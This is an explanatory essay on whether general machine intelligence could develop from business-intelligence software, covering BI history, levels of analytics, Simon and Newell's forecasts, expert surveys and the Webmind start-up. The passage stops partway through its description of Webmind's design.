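# Could general machine intelligence grow out of business-intelligence systems? The forecasts, the attempts and the arguments

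## What is business intelligence, and what would it mean for general intelligence to grow out of it?

Business intelligence (BI) is the software and practices an organisation uses to collect, analyse and report its own data so that people can make decisions. Its familiar products include dashboards and sales reports. *A Call to Rethink Decision Support Software Capabilities*, by Vesset and Gopal of the research firm IDC (2018), puts the world's spending on analytics software and the databases behind it at about $50 billion for 2018. Some people have forecast that such software, or the prediction and decision programs around it, would develop into machine intelligence as general as a person's. Explicit forecasts of this kind are rare. Forecasts that companies will use more AI, or that general AI will arrive by a certain year, are far more common, but neither is a forecast that general intelligence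 will come out of BI.

### From the till to the order

In a hypothetical chain of forty shops selling garden and household goods, the till records the product, price, shop and time whenever a cashier scans a bag of charcoal. If the customer shows a loyalty card, it also records her number. The website and deliveries have separate systems, and the marketing department has a customer list that began as a spreadsheet. How much the chain knows about a sale depends on where it happened. *Big Data and Business Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a bookshop, which can record what it sold and, through a loyalty programme, who bought some of it, while an online store can also record what each visitor looked at.

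These systems exist to run the shops, and none of them is an obvious place to answer a question that cuts across them, such as whether card-holders buy more charcoal online. So the chain copies the records into a data warehouse, a database that gathers records from an organisation's separate systems for analysis. A program extracts the records, transforms them into a common form and loads them. Transforming them is tedious because the tills list charcoal under an abbreviation, the website lists it under a stock number, and the supplier counts it in pallets. According to *Next Generation Business Intelligence and Analytics* (Vo, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), companies keep a second database because analytical queries read enormous numbers of records. If those queries ran on the database that the tills are updating, they would compete with the tills for the machine and could slow down sales.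 The drawback is that analysts have to wait for the next load to see new records.

The part that people see sits on top of the warehouse. A buyer at head office checks a dashboard of charcoal sales by shop and week. A forecasting program estimates next week's sales, and another program turns the estimate into a suggested order, which the buyer accepts, changes or ignores. Systems like this are not new. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes one that the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble set out to build in 1985 to link its sales information with scanner data from shops. Wal-Mart's system held more than 5 terabytes by 1995 and more than 24 in 1997.

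### The four levels of analytics

The industry divides this work into four levels, each addressing a different question. Peter Krensky, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, which advises buyers of business software, set them out in a talk reported in destinationCRM's *Gartner Data and Analytics Summit 2017 Day 2* (2017).

Descriptive analytics identifies what happened, for example that charcoal sales in a chain's northern shops fell by a fifth in June. Diagnostic analytics looks for the reason. An analyst breaks the figure down by shop and day and finds that the entire drop came from six shops that ran out of charcoal after a late delivery. Predictive analytics estimates what will happen. A program uses sales from past summers and the weather forecast to predict that the chain will sell 1,200 bags next week, with a standard deviation of 200.

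Prescriptive analytics recommends what to do, which takes more than a forecast. Suppose every sale lost to an empty shelf costs the chain £3 in profit, and every bag left over at the end of the week costs £1 in storage. The chain then loses least on average if it stocks enough to cover the week's demand with probability 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve, that comes to about 1,335 bags. With 300 already in the stockroom, the program recommends ordering 1,035, whereas a buyer who relied on the forecast alone would have ordered 900. The arithmetic is useful but entirely mechanical, and people supplied the two costs, the one-week horizon and the idea of selling charcoal.

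Vendors often draw the four levels as a ladder, with descriptive analytics at the bottom. The trade site Smart Data Collective reported that speakers at a Gartner summit urged companies to move towards higher "analytic maturity". According to Gartner, most organisations were stuck at the descriptive level, and only 13% made extensive use of prediction.

Vesset and Gopal reject an assumption in the drawing, that a company has to master each level before it can benefit from the next. They propose a loop of seven activities instead (detect, describe, diagnose, predict, prescribe, decide, act) and argue that AI can help with any of them straight away. They present no measurements, and their conclusion is convenient for anyone selling AI-enabled BI software; a BI vendor hosts the paper on its website. But the historical evidence suggests they are right. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral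 student at Harvard, had managers plan the production of laundry equipment with an interactive computer model, using a screen and a light pen. IBM's researchers published their data-warehouse architecture some two decades later. Power notes that systems built around a model generally need no large database. Large companies could already get periodic reports from their computers by the mid-1960s, so they had the lowest level, but their managers could get a program's help in deciding what to do without waiting for the data warehouse.

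A weaker assumption still holds, that good recommendations depend on good records. If the tills miscount, the order for 1,035 bags is wrong, however clever the program. But that doesn't mean the stages must follow a fixed sequence.

Moving up the ladder changes the question the software is used to answer about the business, but not the range of subjects it can deal with. All four levels concern the same charcoal. This matters here because the ladder invites people to imagine a fifth level, where the software has something like a mind.

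### Where the term came from

The word "intelligence" in "business intelligence" has contributed to some confusion. In October 1958 Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, published a paper called *A Business Intelligence System*, which *The Real Pioneer of Business Intelligence (and BI 2.0)* (Elliott, 2007) reprints in full. Luhn took his definition of intelligence from Webster's dictionary, but out of context it could pass for one from a paper on AI. It is the ability to "apprehend the interrelationships of presented facts" in a way that guides "action towards a desired goal".

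The system was designed to route documents. A machine would count the words in each incoming report, pick out the sentences in which the frequent words clustered, and print them as an abstract. It would also reduce the report to a pattern of words and compare the pattern with a stored profile of each "action point", Luhn's term for a person or department with work to do. If the match was close enough, a printer at the action point would print the title. The recipient could telephone for the abstract, then for the whole document, and every acceptance would update the profile. As interests in the profile aged, the system would require a closer match for them. Luhn also used "business" broadly, to include science, law and defence. The design includes no sales figures, and it leaves the people at the action points to apprehend the facts.

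Power credits the modern sense of the term to Howard Dresner of Gartner, who in 1989 promoted BI as an umbrella term for methods of improving business decisions with "fact-based support systems". But Monash (2007), in *Disputed history of the term Business Intelligence*, recalls Dresner telling him that he and his colleagues at the computer maker DEC had coined the term earlier, and a former colleague says much the same in Marketing Insider Group's *Executive Insights*. A commenter on Monash's post mentions a count of at least 162 indexed articles that used the phrase before 1989. Dresner probably popularized the term but didn't invent it.

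According to SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, today's common BI tools come more from the computer models of the 1960s than from Luhn's paper. Those models led to the decision-support system, a program that supplies data, models or recommendations to help a person make a decision but leaves the choice to them. Anthony Gorry and Scott Morton introduced the name in 1971. They argued that the management information systems of the time dealt mainly with structured decisions, which follow a routine, and that managers needed another sort of program for decisions that do not.

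Power describes BI systems as generally belonging to the data-driven branch of decision support, which gives people access to large stores of company records. Other branches rely on models, such as Scott Morton's, or on the coded knowledge of experts. The garden chain combines two branches, since its dashboard is data-driven and its order calculation is a model. Vesset and Gopal complain that most BI only delivered information. It gave people a chart but no way to compare alternatives or weigh risks, so they fell back on spreadsheets and gut feeling.

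Definitions of BI still vary a good deal. Farrokhi and Pokorádi (2012) collect more than a dozen in *The necessities for building a model to evaluate Business Intelligence projects*, from a "management philosophy" to a system that queries historical records and prints periodic summaries. Such loose definitions can mislead anyone judging a forecast that general intelligence will grow out of BI. If BI means any software that helps a company make decisions, almost any future AI will count as BI, and the forecast will come true by definition.

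### General intelligence, and what a forecast of a route claims

Artificial general intelligence, usually shortened to AGI, is a machine's ability to do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, including tasks that nobody built it for. Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. The charcoal forecaster is narrow, and would stay narrow even if its forecasts became perfect, because it could do nothing with a landlord's letter about the lease on one of the shops.

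Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes testing machines with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in steps. One of the higher steps requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains, which is close to the definition above, and the top step requires success in all of them. The paper also treats metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, as a precondition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is itself not general "in any meaningful way", and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The disagreement matters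 for judging whether a given AI model qualifies, but it makes little difference to the garden chain, whose programs fall short on every one of these measures.

Automating more of a business's decisions also doesn't make its software more general. TDWI's *Artificial Intelligence May Transition Decision Support to Actual Decision-Making*, written when IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was still the leading example of AI, predicted that AI would take some decisions out of managers' hands. That would happen if the chain let its program order charcoal without asking the buyer, but the program would be as narrow as before. The article still kept people on hand for "unforeseen exceptions", and a program would show general ability by handling those.

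Most forecasts about AGI concern a date. Herbert Simon's much-quoted sentence of 1965, that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do, gives a deadline and, taken alone, says nothing about what kind of program would meet it. A forecast of a route makes a further claim, about ancestry: the first generally intelligent systems will descend from this line of work and not from some other. It can be wrong even if AGI arrives on schedule. In terms of probability,

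P(AGI comes from BI) = P(AGI arrives) × P(it came from BI, given that it arrived).

As an illustration, someone who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive this century, and who thinks there is a 5% chance it will have grown out of BI if it does, should put the chance of both at 4%. Evidence that AGI is near raises the first probability but not the second, and it may lower the second if the systems getting close did not develop from BI.

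### Four versions of the claim

The claim that general intelligence will grow out of business intelligence can mean at least four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

| Version | What it claims | What would count as its coming true |
|---|---|---|
| Product claim | A BI product will itself become generally intelligent through successive improvements. | A vendor keeps improving its BI product until that product does most cognitive tasks about as well as people, without taking the ability from a general model made elsewhere. |
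| Method claim | The techniques of business prediction and decision-making, extended far enough, yield general intelligence. | Somebody builds a generally intelligent system whose central techniques are recognisably those of business forecasting and optimisation. |
| Combination claim | Many specialised business programs, linked together, will amount to general intelligence. | A linked set of narrow business programs handles most cognitive tasks, including many that no single program in the set could do. |
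| Supply claim | Business use supplies the money, tasks and data from which others build general intelligence. | The builders of a generally intelligent system turn out to have depended on business use for a large part of their money, tasks or data. |

The product claim has to exclude general ability that comes from an outside model. Suppose the vendor of the chain's dashboard connects it to another company's general AI model, and the dashboard can then answer questions about the lease. The product has gained general ability, but its own earlier versions contributed nothing to it. The combination claim similarly requires the generality to come from linking the systems. Luhn already imagined a hierarchy in which one system would serve several more specialised ones, but he expected it only to improve the routing of documents.

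The method claim and the product claim could each be true without the other. A university laboratory could prove the method claim with techniques from demand forecasting and never sell a dashboard. A vendor could in principle make the product claim true by replacing its old techniques with newly invented ones. Real ventures have mixed the two claims. Webmind, a start-up of the late 1990s, pursued business products and a thinking machine together. For each success or failure, it therefore helps to ask which claim it bears on.

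The supply claim requires much less than the other three, and it could be true even if they are all false. For example, a laboratory with no history in BI could build a general model by its own methods. The garden chain and thousands of other companies might then pay to use it, and their fees would buy the computers for the next version. Their staff might also bring it work that its builders would never have thought of, such as matching deliveries that a supplier counts in pallets with sales that the tills count in bags. If the model reached general intelligence after some years of this, business customers would have paid for it and helped to shape it. But no BI product would have become generally intelligent, the chain's ordering formula would have played no part in the design, and the forecaster and the dashboard would still be limited to charcoal, whether or not they were linked.

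## Who has forecast this route, and what have they predicted?

Very few people have forecast that general intelligence would grow out of business software. Ben Goertzel predicted it of his start-up, Webmind. The others who came close were management scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who wrote before anyone sold BI under that name.

### Simon and Newell's predictions

Management science, or operations research, uses mathematics to improve an organisation's decisions. The garden chain's order for 1,035 bags of charcoal is a small example. By the mid-1950s some people in the field were forecasting that it would automate management. *Automatic Management*, in the second volume of the journal *Management Science*, predicted that scientific research would make management "increasingly automatic".

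Herbert Simon made a much bolder forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the address with Allen Newell. Both were among the founders of AI, and they later shared the Turing Award. They published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length.

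The argument starts from a limitation of operations research. A well-structured problem can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved with a known, feasible computation. A problem is ill-structured if its variables are not numbers, as when an executive has to find the words for a sick-leave policy, or if its goal is vague, as when a company asks how well its public relations department is doing. It is also ill-structured if there is no workable procedure for solving it, which Simon and Newell thought was true of most practical problems. Operations research had therefore done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president, whose important decisions were mostly ill-structured. In the garden chain, the charcoal order is a well-structured problem once somebody has supplied a forecast and the two costs, but deciding whether to give up charcoal and go into garden design is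 ill-structured.

Simon and Newell claimed that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. The programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search but don't guarantee that it will succeed. If a proof takes eight steps and a program can choose among ten moves at each, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences to try. A rule of thumb that keeps only the two most promising moves at each step reduces this to 2⁸, or 256, but it may discard the sequence that gives the proof.

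Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written a program that used heuristics to prove mathematical theorems. Simon also told his audience about programs that could learn to tell a written O from an A, play a fair game of checkers, or compose counterpoint. Only one of the programs he described did a company's work, designing small electric motors for a manufacturer to its customers' specifications. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

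On this evidence, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. The best-known early success came in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, this prediction was also about thirty years late.

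The other two are harder to score. Simon predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but he didn't say how many critics or which ones. A competent judge had already told him that the music composed on ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was interesting, so on a lenient reading the prediction had nearly come true when he made it.

The fourth prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Many theories could fit the second description. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein also remark that almost anyone but Simon would find it bold to claim that a program can be a psychological theory at all. This suggests that most psychologists did not accept his view, within ten years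 or later.

Simon's fifth prediction, which had no deadline, was in effect a forecast of general intelligence. He said machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Colleagues objected at once. One was Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions. His letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." *Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each one. Bellman's joke applies better to their undated prediction than to the other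 four, which anyone could check after ten years.

Simon never recanted. Four decades later, in an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to accept unless one ignores the dates, which were a large part of the predictions.

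Deep Blue's victory also weakened one of the reasons for expecting general intelligence soon. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history of the field which says that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean reaching "the core of human intellectual behavior". They expected to find principles in chess that they could use elsewhere. Deep Blue played better chess than any person but could not do other intellectual work, such as drafting a company policy. A forecast based on success at one hard, well-defined task, such as chess or stock control, therefore needs a further reason why the ability would extend to other tasks.

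Of the four versions of the BI route, Simon and Newell's address is closest to the method claim, that general intelligence could grow out of the techniques of business decision-making. The paper's subtitle calls heuristic problem solving the next advance in operations research. But Simon and Newell expected the existing techniques to go on solving well-structured problems while researchers doing "fundamental research" worked out how people solve the rest. They thought business would get the new ability from that research, not from improvements to the existing techniques.

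*Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011), a doctoral thesis in history, argues that the research later known as AI grew out of studies of mental work, in an attempt to automate routine decisions in large organisations. A defender of the method claim could cite this as evidence that AI research began with business. If Mamo is right, AI and BI share an origin in the offices of the mid-twentieth century, but the method claim requires one to have developed from the other. If a shared origin were enough, every AI program with roots in the 1950s, including chess programs, would count as having come from business software.

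### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Simon developed the argument for managers in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He placed decisions on a scale from programmed to non-programmed. A programmed decision is routine, and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. A non-programmed decision is new, or important, or so hard to define that no procedure exists, so the organisation has to fall back on "whatever general capacity it has for intelligent, adaptive, problem-oriented action".

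That phrase connects a book about management to a forecast about general intelligence. A computer might need only a clever program to take over one non-programmed decision, but to take over the whole class it would need the general capacity in Simon's definition, because by that definition nobody can write the procedure in advance.

He thought computers would take over both kinds. Programmed decisions were the easier case, since the mathematics of operations research was already replacing clerks' habits and managers' rules of thumb. For non-programmed decisions he relied on heuristics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

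1. The two kinds of decision differ in degree, with no sharp boundary between them.
2. People make non-programmed decisions by heuristic search, and what they call judgement or intuition is a form of it.
3. A computer can carry out a heuristic search.
4. So no part of the scale is closed to computers.

Simon was still defending the first step thirteen years later. Simon (1973) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that many problems people treat as well structured are better regarded as ill structured. He saw no reason to think AI would need a new type of process to solve ill-structured problems.

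The argument depends most on its second step, and the evidence for that step in 1957 was thin. A program that finds proofs in logic has a fixed set of permitted moves and an exact test for success. The executive with the sick-leave policy has neither. She has to decide what would count as a good policy, and may change her mind after reading a draft. Simon could answer that this is also a search, for a goal as well as for the means to it. That may be true, but the difficulty is then to find rules of thumb that make the search manageable, and a theorem-prover's rules don't help with sick leave. Even if all four steps are sound, they show only that computers could one day make such decisions, not when they will.

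Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would "technologically" be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, the year of his book *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In 1960 the editors of a volume had asked Simon whether machines would be managing the corporation by 1985, and the 1965 book took up the same question.

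Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including work in rough physical surroundings, service jobs that depend on face-to-face contact, and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". It would be odd for people to keep so many jobs if machines could do anything.

But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or settle 10 disputes with suppliers, and a manager can write 5 reports or settle 5 disputes. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to settle one dispute it could write 10 reports, while the manager could write only 1. As long as machine time is scarce, the company does best to leave disputes to the manager. So Simon may have meant exactly what he wrote,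 that machines would be able to do all the work and companies would still find it cheaper to give some of it to people. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short study of how to divide work between people and computers, similarly argues that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice would depend less on what computers could do and more on the economic and other consequences.

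On either reading, the forecast was wrong about what machines would be able to do. If the twenty years began in 1960, they ended in 1980, and Muehlhauser quotes a historian of AI who wrote that the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" at the end of the 1970s than it had a decade earlier. The forecast was still wrong if they began in 1965. *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems*, a collection of papers, marks 1985 as the twentieth anniversary of Simon's book. In its description of the collection, the publisher doubts that even Simon had expected computer hardware to improve so much, but sees little reason for "complacency and satisfaction" about people's ability to tame it.

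### Gorry and Scott Morton's moving line

Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) built the first framework for decision-support systems, starting from Simon's distinction but drawing a much more modest conclusion. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* set out to explain why computer systems had done little to change how managers made decisions, even though companies had spent fifteen years and a great deal of money on them.

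Gorry and Scott Morton renamed Simon's "programmed" and "nonprogrammed" decisions "structured" and "unstructured", because the old words suggested that the difference depended on computers rather than on the problem. They also borrowed his three phases of decision-making. "Intelligence", used in the military sense, is the search for situations that require a decision, "design" is working out possible courses of action, and "choice" is picking one. A decision is fully structured when somebody can write a rule for every phase.

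Reordering stock was their example. When stock falls to a set level, the program has found its problem. It works out the quantity from a formula and places the order. The formula they mention is the economic order quantity. In the textbook version a shop sells D units a week at a steady rate, pays a fixed charge K for each delivery, and pays h to keep one unit for a week. The cheapest amount to order at a time is

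Q = √(2DK / h).

If the garden chain sells 1,200 bags of charcoal a week, pays £150 for a delivery and pays £1 to store a bag for a week, then Q is 600, or two deliveries a week. Deliveries cost £300 a week, and so does storage, because the chain holds 300 bags on average. With bigger orders it would spend more on storage than it saved on deliveries, and with smaller ones the reverse.

Gorry and Scott Morton recall that in most organisations a well-paid middle manager used to decide when and how much stock to reorder, and that the quality of the decision could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 the formula did better on average than most people, at least for standard items. The decision had moved from unstructured to structured, and they expected other decisions to keep doing the same.

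An argument for the BI route could start here, since if the line keeps moving, it might seem that computers must eventually make every decision. Gorry and Scott Morton denied even that computers would replace managers, because there is "an infinite set of problems" and "for every one we solve there are ten to turn our attention to". The ten is a figure of speech, as they didn't count any problems. Some evidence supported them. In a chapter of Myers's collection *The Impact of Computers on Management*, Klahr and Leavitt reported that middle managers had "not been swept away". But they attributed the effects so far to ordinary data processing and operations research, and thought the effects of heuristic programming were still to come. The survival of middle managers was therefore weak evidence for or against Simon's forecast.

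The better reason to doubt that a moving line leads to general intelligence is that Gorry and Scott Morton thought decisions crossed it one at a time. An analyst works with a manager to draw out the unspoken model she uses for a particular decision, and they formalise whatever parts of it they can. The next decision needs another model. After a hundred decisions the company may be much better run, but none of its hundred models helps with the next decision until somebody has studied that one too. Simon was looking for a single general capacity, while Gorry and Scott Morton offered a way to need it less often.

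The two views differ on whether the methods learned on one decision carry over to the next. Simon thought they would, because he believed people used the same basic kinds of search everywhere. If he was right, work on management decisions might eventually produce a general system, but if each decision depends mostly on knowledge of its own subject, the work will produce a large collection of narrow programs.

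According to the combination claim, such a library might still amount to general intelligence if somebody linked the programs together. In 1971, companies already had plans to link their systems, called the "total systems approach". Each system's output would feed directly into another, and all the systems would rely on the detailed records used to control daily operations. Gorry and Scott Morton thought the plan was at best uneconomic and at worst based on a "potentially fatal misconception".

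They reasoned that controlling daily operations requires frequent, detailed and accurate records, mostly from inside the company. Strategic planning occasionally needs broad information, much of it from outside, which doesn't have to be very accurate. A planner making a five-year sales forecast could do as well with a sample of the accounts as with every entry. They also thought that most managers already had enough information but lacked good ways of thinking about it. This doesn't refute the combination claim, because the advocates of total systems were promising managers better information, not a mind. Still, two founders of decision support thought that linking a company's systems might not help even with a sales forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting a great deal from it.

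A few years earlier *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a note in *Management Science*, had shown how easily a forecast of this kind can come true if automation is defined loosely. Its answer was yes if automation meant systems planning, buying the latest machines, or using mathematics "beyond that of simple arithmetic". By the last definition, the garden chain automated its management when it bought a forecasting program. The note separately discussed the idea that all decisions could be made in advance, and only that would have come anywhere near what Simon predicted.

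### Routes that AI researchers expected

Other pioneers of AI also predicted human-level machines within a few decades. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Few of them described a route, but the mathematician I. J. Good did in a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser quotes. His route did not involve business software. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

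In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, predicted that computers would eventually handle "a large fraction of low-level decisions". He thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He didn't think the first development had to lead to the second, though forecasters often conflate the two. He was right that computers could take over many low-level decisions without becoming smarter than people.

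The 1980s were the obvious time for success in business to persuade people that general intelligence would come from decision programs. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a specialist. One called R1 configured orders at the computer maker DEC, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. Over the decade, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions.

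Yet Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful narrow programs. Only three of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI in one collection date from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power to predict when machines would match an estimate of the human brain's, and they had little to do with expert systems.

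The collection may well have missed some forecasts of this route. About 70% of the forecasts in it come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns that the people who assembled the collection had ties to some of these groups and might have found different forecasts through other contacts. They could easily have missed a vendor who forecast general intelligence in a trade magazine in 1985. The lack of BI forecasts in the collection is therefore evidence that AI researchers and futurists rarely expected this route, but much weaker evidence about what people in business expected.

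Muehlhauser does quote the business press of the time, which was cautious. A *Fortune* article of 1984 described an "information fusion" system, promised by some enthusiasts, that would gather information from many sources by itself, analyse it, and offer conclusions and advice. BI vendors later tried to sell much the same thing. *Fortune* called it a fantasy, "years and years away". Even the enthusiasts were promising only a good adviser, which might be no more general than a charcoal forecast. Two years earlier the same journalist had warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple program that works as the beginning of a truly intelligent one. Those who tried to go further had usually found that the number of possibilities to search grew far too fast.

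### What surveys have asked

Surveys of experts have mostly covered when general machine intelligence will arrive, not what it will grow out of. The earliest that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Their answers indicate how far optimism had spread beyond Simon and Minsky, but not whether they expected the machines to begin as business programs.

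*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a small 2011 poll that asked who would first develop human-level machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a questionnaire to people at a machine intelligence conference organised by their institute at Oxford and received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would be developed by 2050.

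Respondents estimated how likely each type of organisation was to build it. The form listed industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, and an open-source project, with a space for other answers. Industry, academia and the military were the most common answers, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The category "industry" is far too wide for its support to count as support for the BI route. It would include a company that had never sold a business product but built a general model from scratch. At most, the answer puts an upper limit on the chance that a BI vendor gets there first, since BI vendors are only part of industry. The answer also bears only on the product claim. If a university built general intelligence out of forecasting techniques, the method claim would be true and the right answer would be "academia".

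The poll's closest matches to the BI route were write-in answers. One named "the finance industry", and another proposed that human-level AI would be "accidentally produced from a narrow AI project". Another suggested that it would come from environmental bacteria. Each write-in was one respondent's idea, given without an argument, and the respondent who named the finance industry may have been thinking only of how common narrow prediction programs are there.

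Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level AI within five years. This question has had less attention, but it bears more directly on the route. The two dozen answers include mouse, dog and monkey emulations, a machine with the mind of a toddler, victory in an Oxford-style debate, and an AI that could do AI research as well as a person. Nobody named anything that a business program might do, such as running a company or a department without supervision. With so few respondents this doesn't prove much, but they had thought about the subject a good deal, and on average rated their earlier interest close to "minor research focus".

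Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking their results with "a large grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, some had come in groups that probably shared opinions, and more than half of those at the conference didn't reply. The questionnaire also asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected a very close copy, 12 a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 something completely artificial, which is not statistically different from an even split. The last category would include a business program, along with almost every other kind of software.

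Other surveys have asked about research approaches, which comes nearer to the method claim. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in 2011. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's summary, the respondents strongly favoured designs that integrate several paradigms of AI. This somewhat resembles the combination claim, since in both cases generality would come from joining parts, but the parts are different. Designers of an integrated system might join a program for logical reasoning to one for learning, choosing each for what it added to the whole. The combination claim is that a mind will come out of connecting programs for stock control, pricing and payroll, which companies built for their own reasons.

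Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about approaches in their 2012–13 survey, and large datasets were among them. This is probably as close as a standard survey question gets to BI, which relies on large collections of records, but it still isn't very close. A dataset can consist of photographs or the text of books as well as till receipts, so a researcher could expect large datasets to matter a great deal and expect nothing from the garden chain's data warehouse. To test the BI route, a survey would have to ask whether the first general system will descend from a business product, or from the techniques inside one, and name the alternatives.

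### What software companies say

The companies that sell business software have the most to gain from a forecast that it will become generally intelligent. Salesforce, best known for software that keeps track of a company's customers, says it is pursuing "Enterprise General Intelligence". But it also says that this is not AGI, so the phrase is not such a forecast, although it sounds like one.

The disclaimer matters because "general" in a company's slogan can mean general enough for the buyer. If a system answered the garden chain's customers, checked its invoices and ordered its charcoal without mistakes, the chain might reasonably call it general, even if it could do nothing else.

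The trade's other forecasts are also about companies using more automation. TDWI, for example, predicted that AI would take some decisions out of managers' hands. Gartner's call for companies to move up the levels of analytics was advice, not a forecast. Vendors have good commercial reasons to promise no more than this. A buyer at the garden chain can check within a few months whether a program orders charcoal better than she does, but she is unlikely to pay extra for the prospect that a later version will be able to do everything else.

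## What happened when companies tried to build general intelligence from business products?

The clearest test of the forecast is Webmind, a New York start-up that tried to build a thinking machine and sell business software based on the same code. Ben Goertzel, who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities, founded it with a group that included Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. They incorporated it in August 1997 as Intelligenesis. It closed less than four years later without having built a thinking machine. The reasons the company failed were somewhat different from the problems that were delaying the machine.

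### One program, two descriptions

In *WebMind: Self-Organizing, Network-Based Business Intelligence*, a paper from about 1998, Goertzel described the Webmind program as both a BI product and a mind. He wrote that no BI problem lay outside its domain, and called it "the first unified computational mind". A company would install it on its intranet, the private network joining its computers, and those computers would together run one mind. The public internet was too slow for that, so the Webminds of different companies would exchange questions and answers, more as people do. Faster connections might eventually join them into a single system, so each intranet was potentially "a lobe of a global business intelligence system".

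This is an unusually pure form of the product claim, since the product itself was supposed to think. It differs from the combination claim, despite the talk of lobes, because the lobes would all be copies of one program that Goertzel had designed as a mind, not a set of different business programs.

The everyday uses proposed for Webmind were modest. *Where WM could be used in ordinary software*, an undated list of ideas, includes demand planning, forecasts inside a spreadsheet and sorting e-mail, with Webmind as "the intelligence inside various products". For demand planning, the garden chain could have bought it to predict charcoal sales.

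Goertzel defined intelligence as "the capability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". Webmind's main goal was to answer people's questions well, which it would measure by asking the user or by counting how often the user had to rephrase the question. Its environment was the internet, the company's data and the people who used them.

The definition leaves out breadth, which general intelligence also requires. Predicting the price of Treasury bonds is arguably a complex goal in a complex environment, so a program could score well on the definition and still be unable to do anything else. Goertzel conceded that Webmind had no general intuitive understanding of the human world, though he claimed it had one of its own world of online data. He was relying on the goal of answering questions, which a market predictor doesn't have, to supply breadth, because people can ask about anything.

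### How Webmind was supposed to think

Suppose the garden chain had installed Webmind on its intranet. The program would first turn the chain's information into nodes, small data structures that each stand for one thing. The weekly charcoal sales would become a node for numerical data, and the landlord's letter about the lease a node for text. Webmind could take in records from a data warehouse in the same way. Other nodes would stand for words, for categories and for concepts that the program had formed itself.

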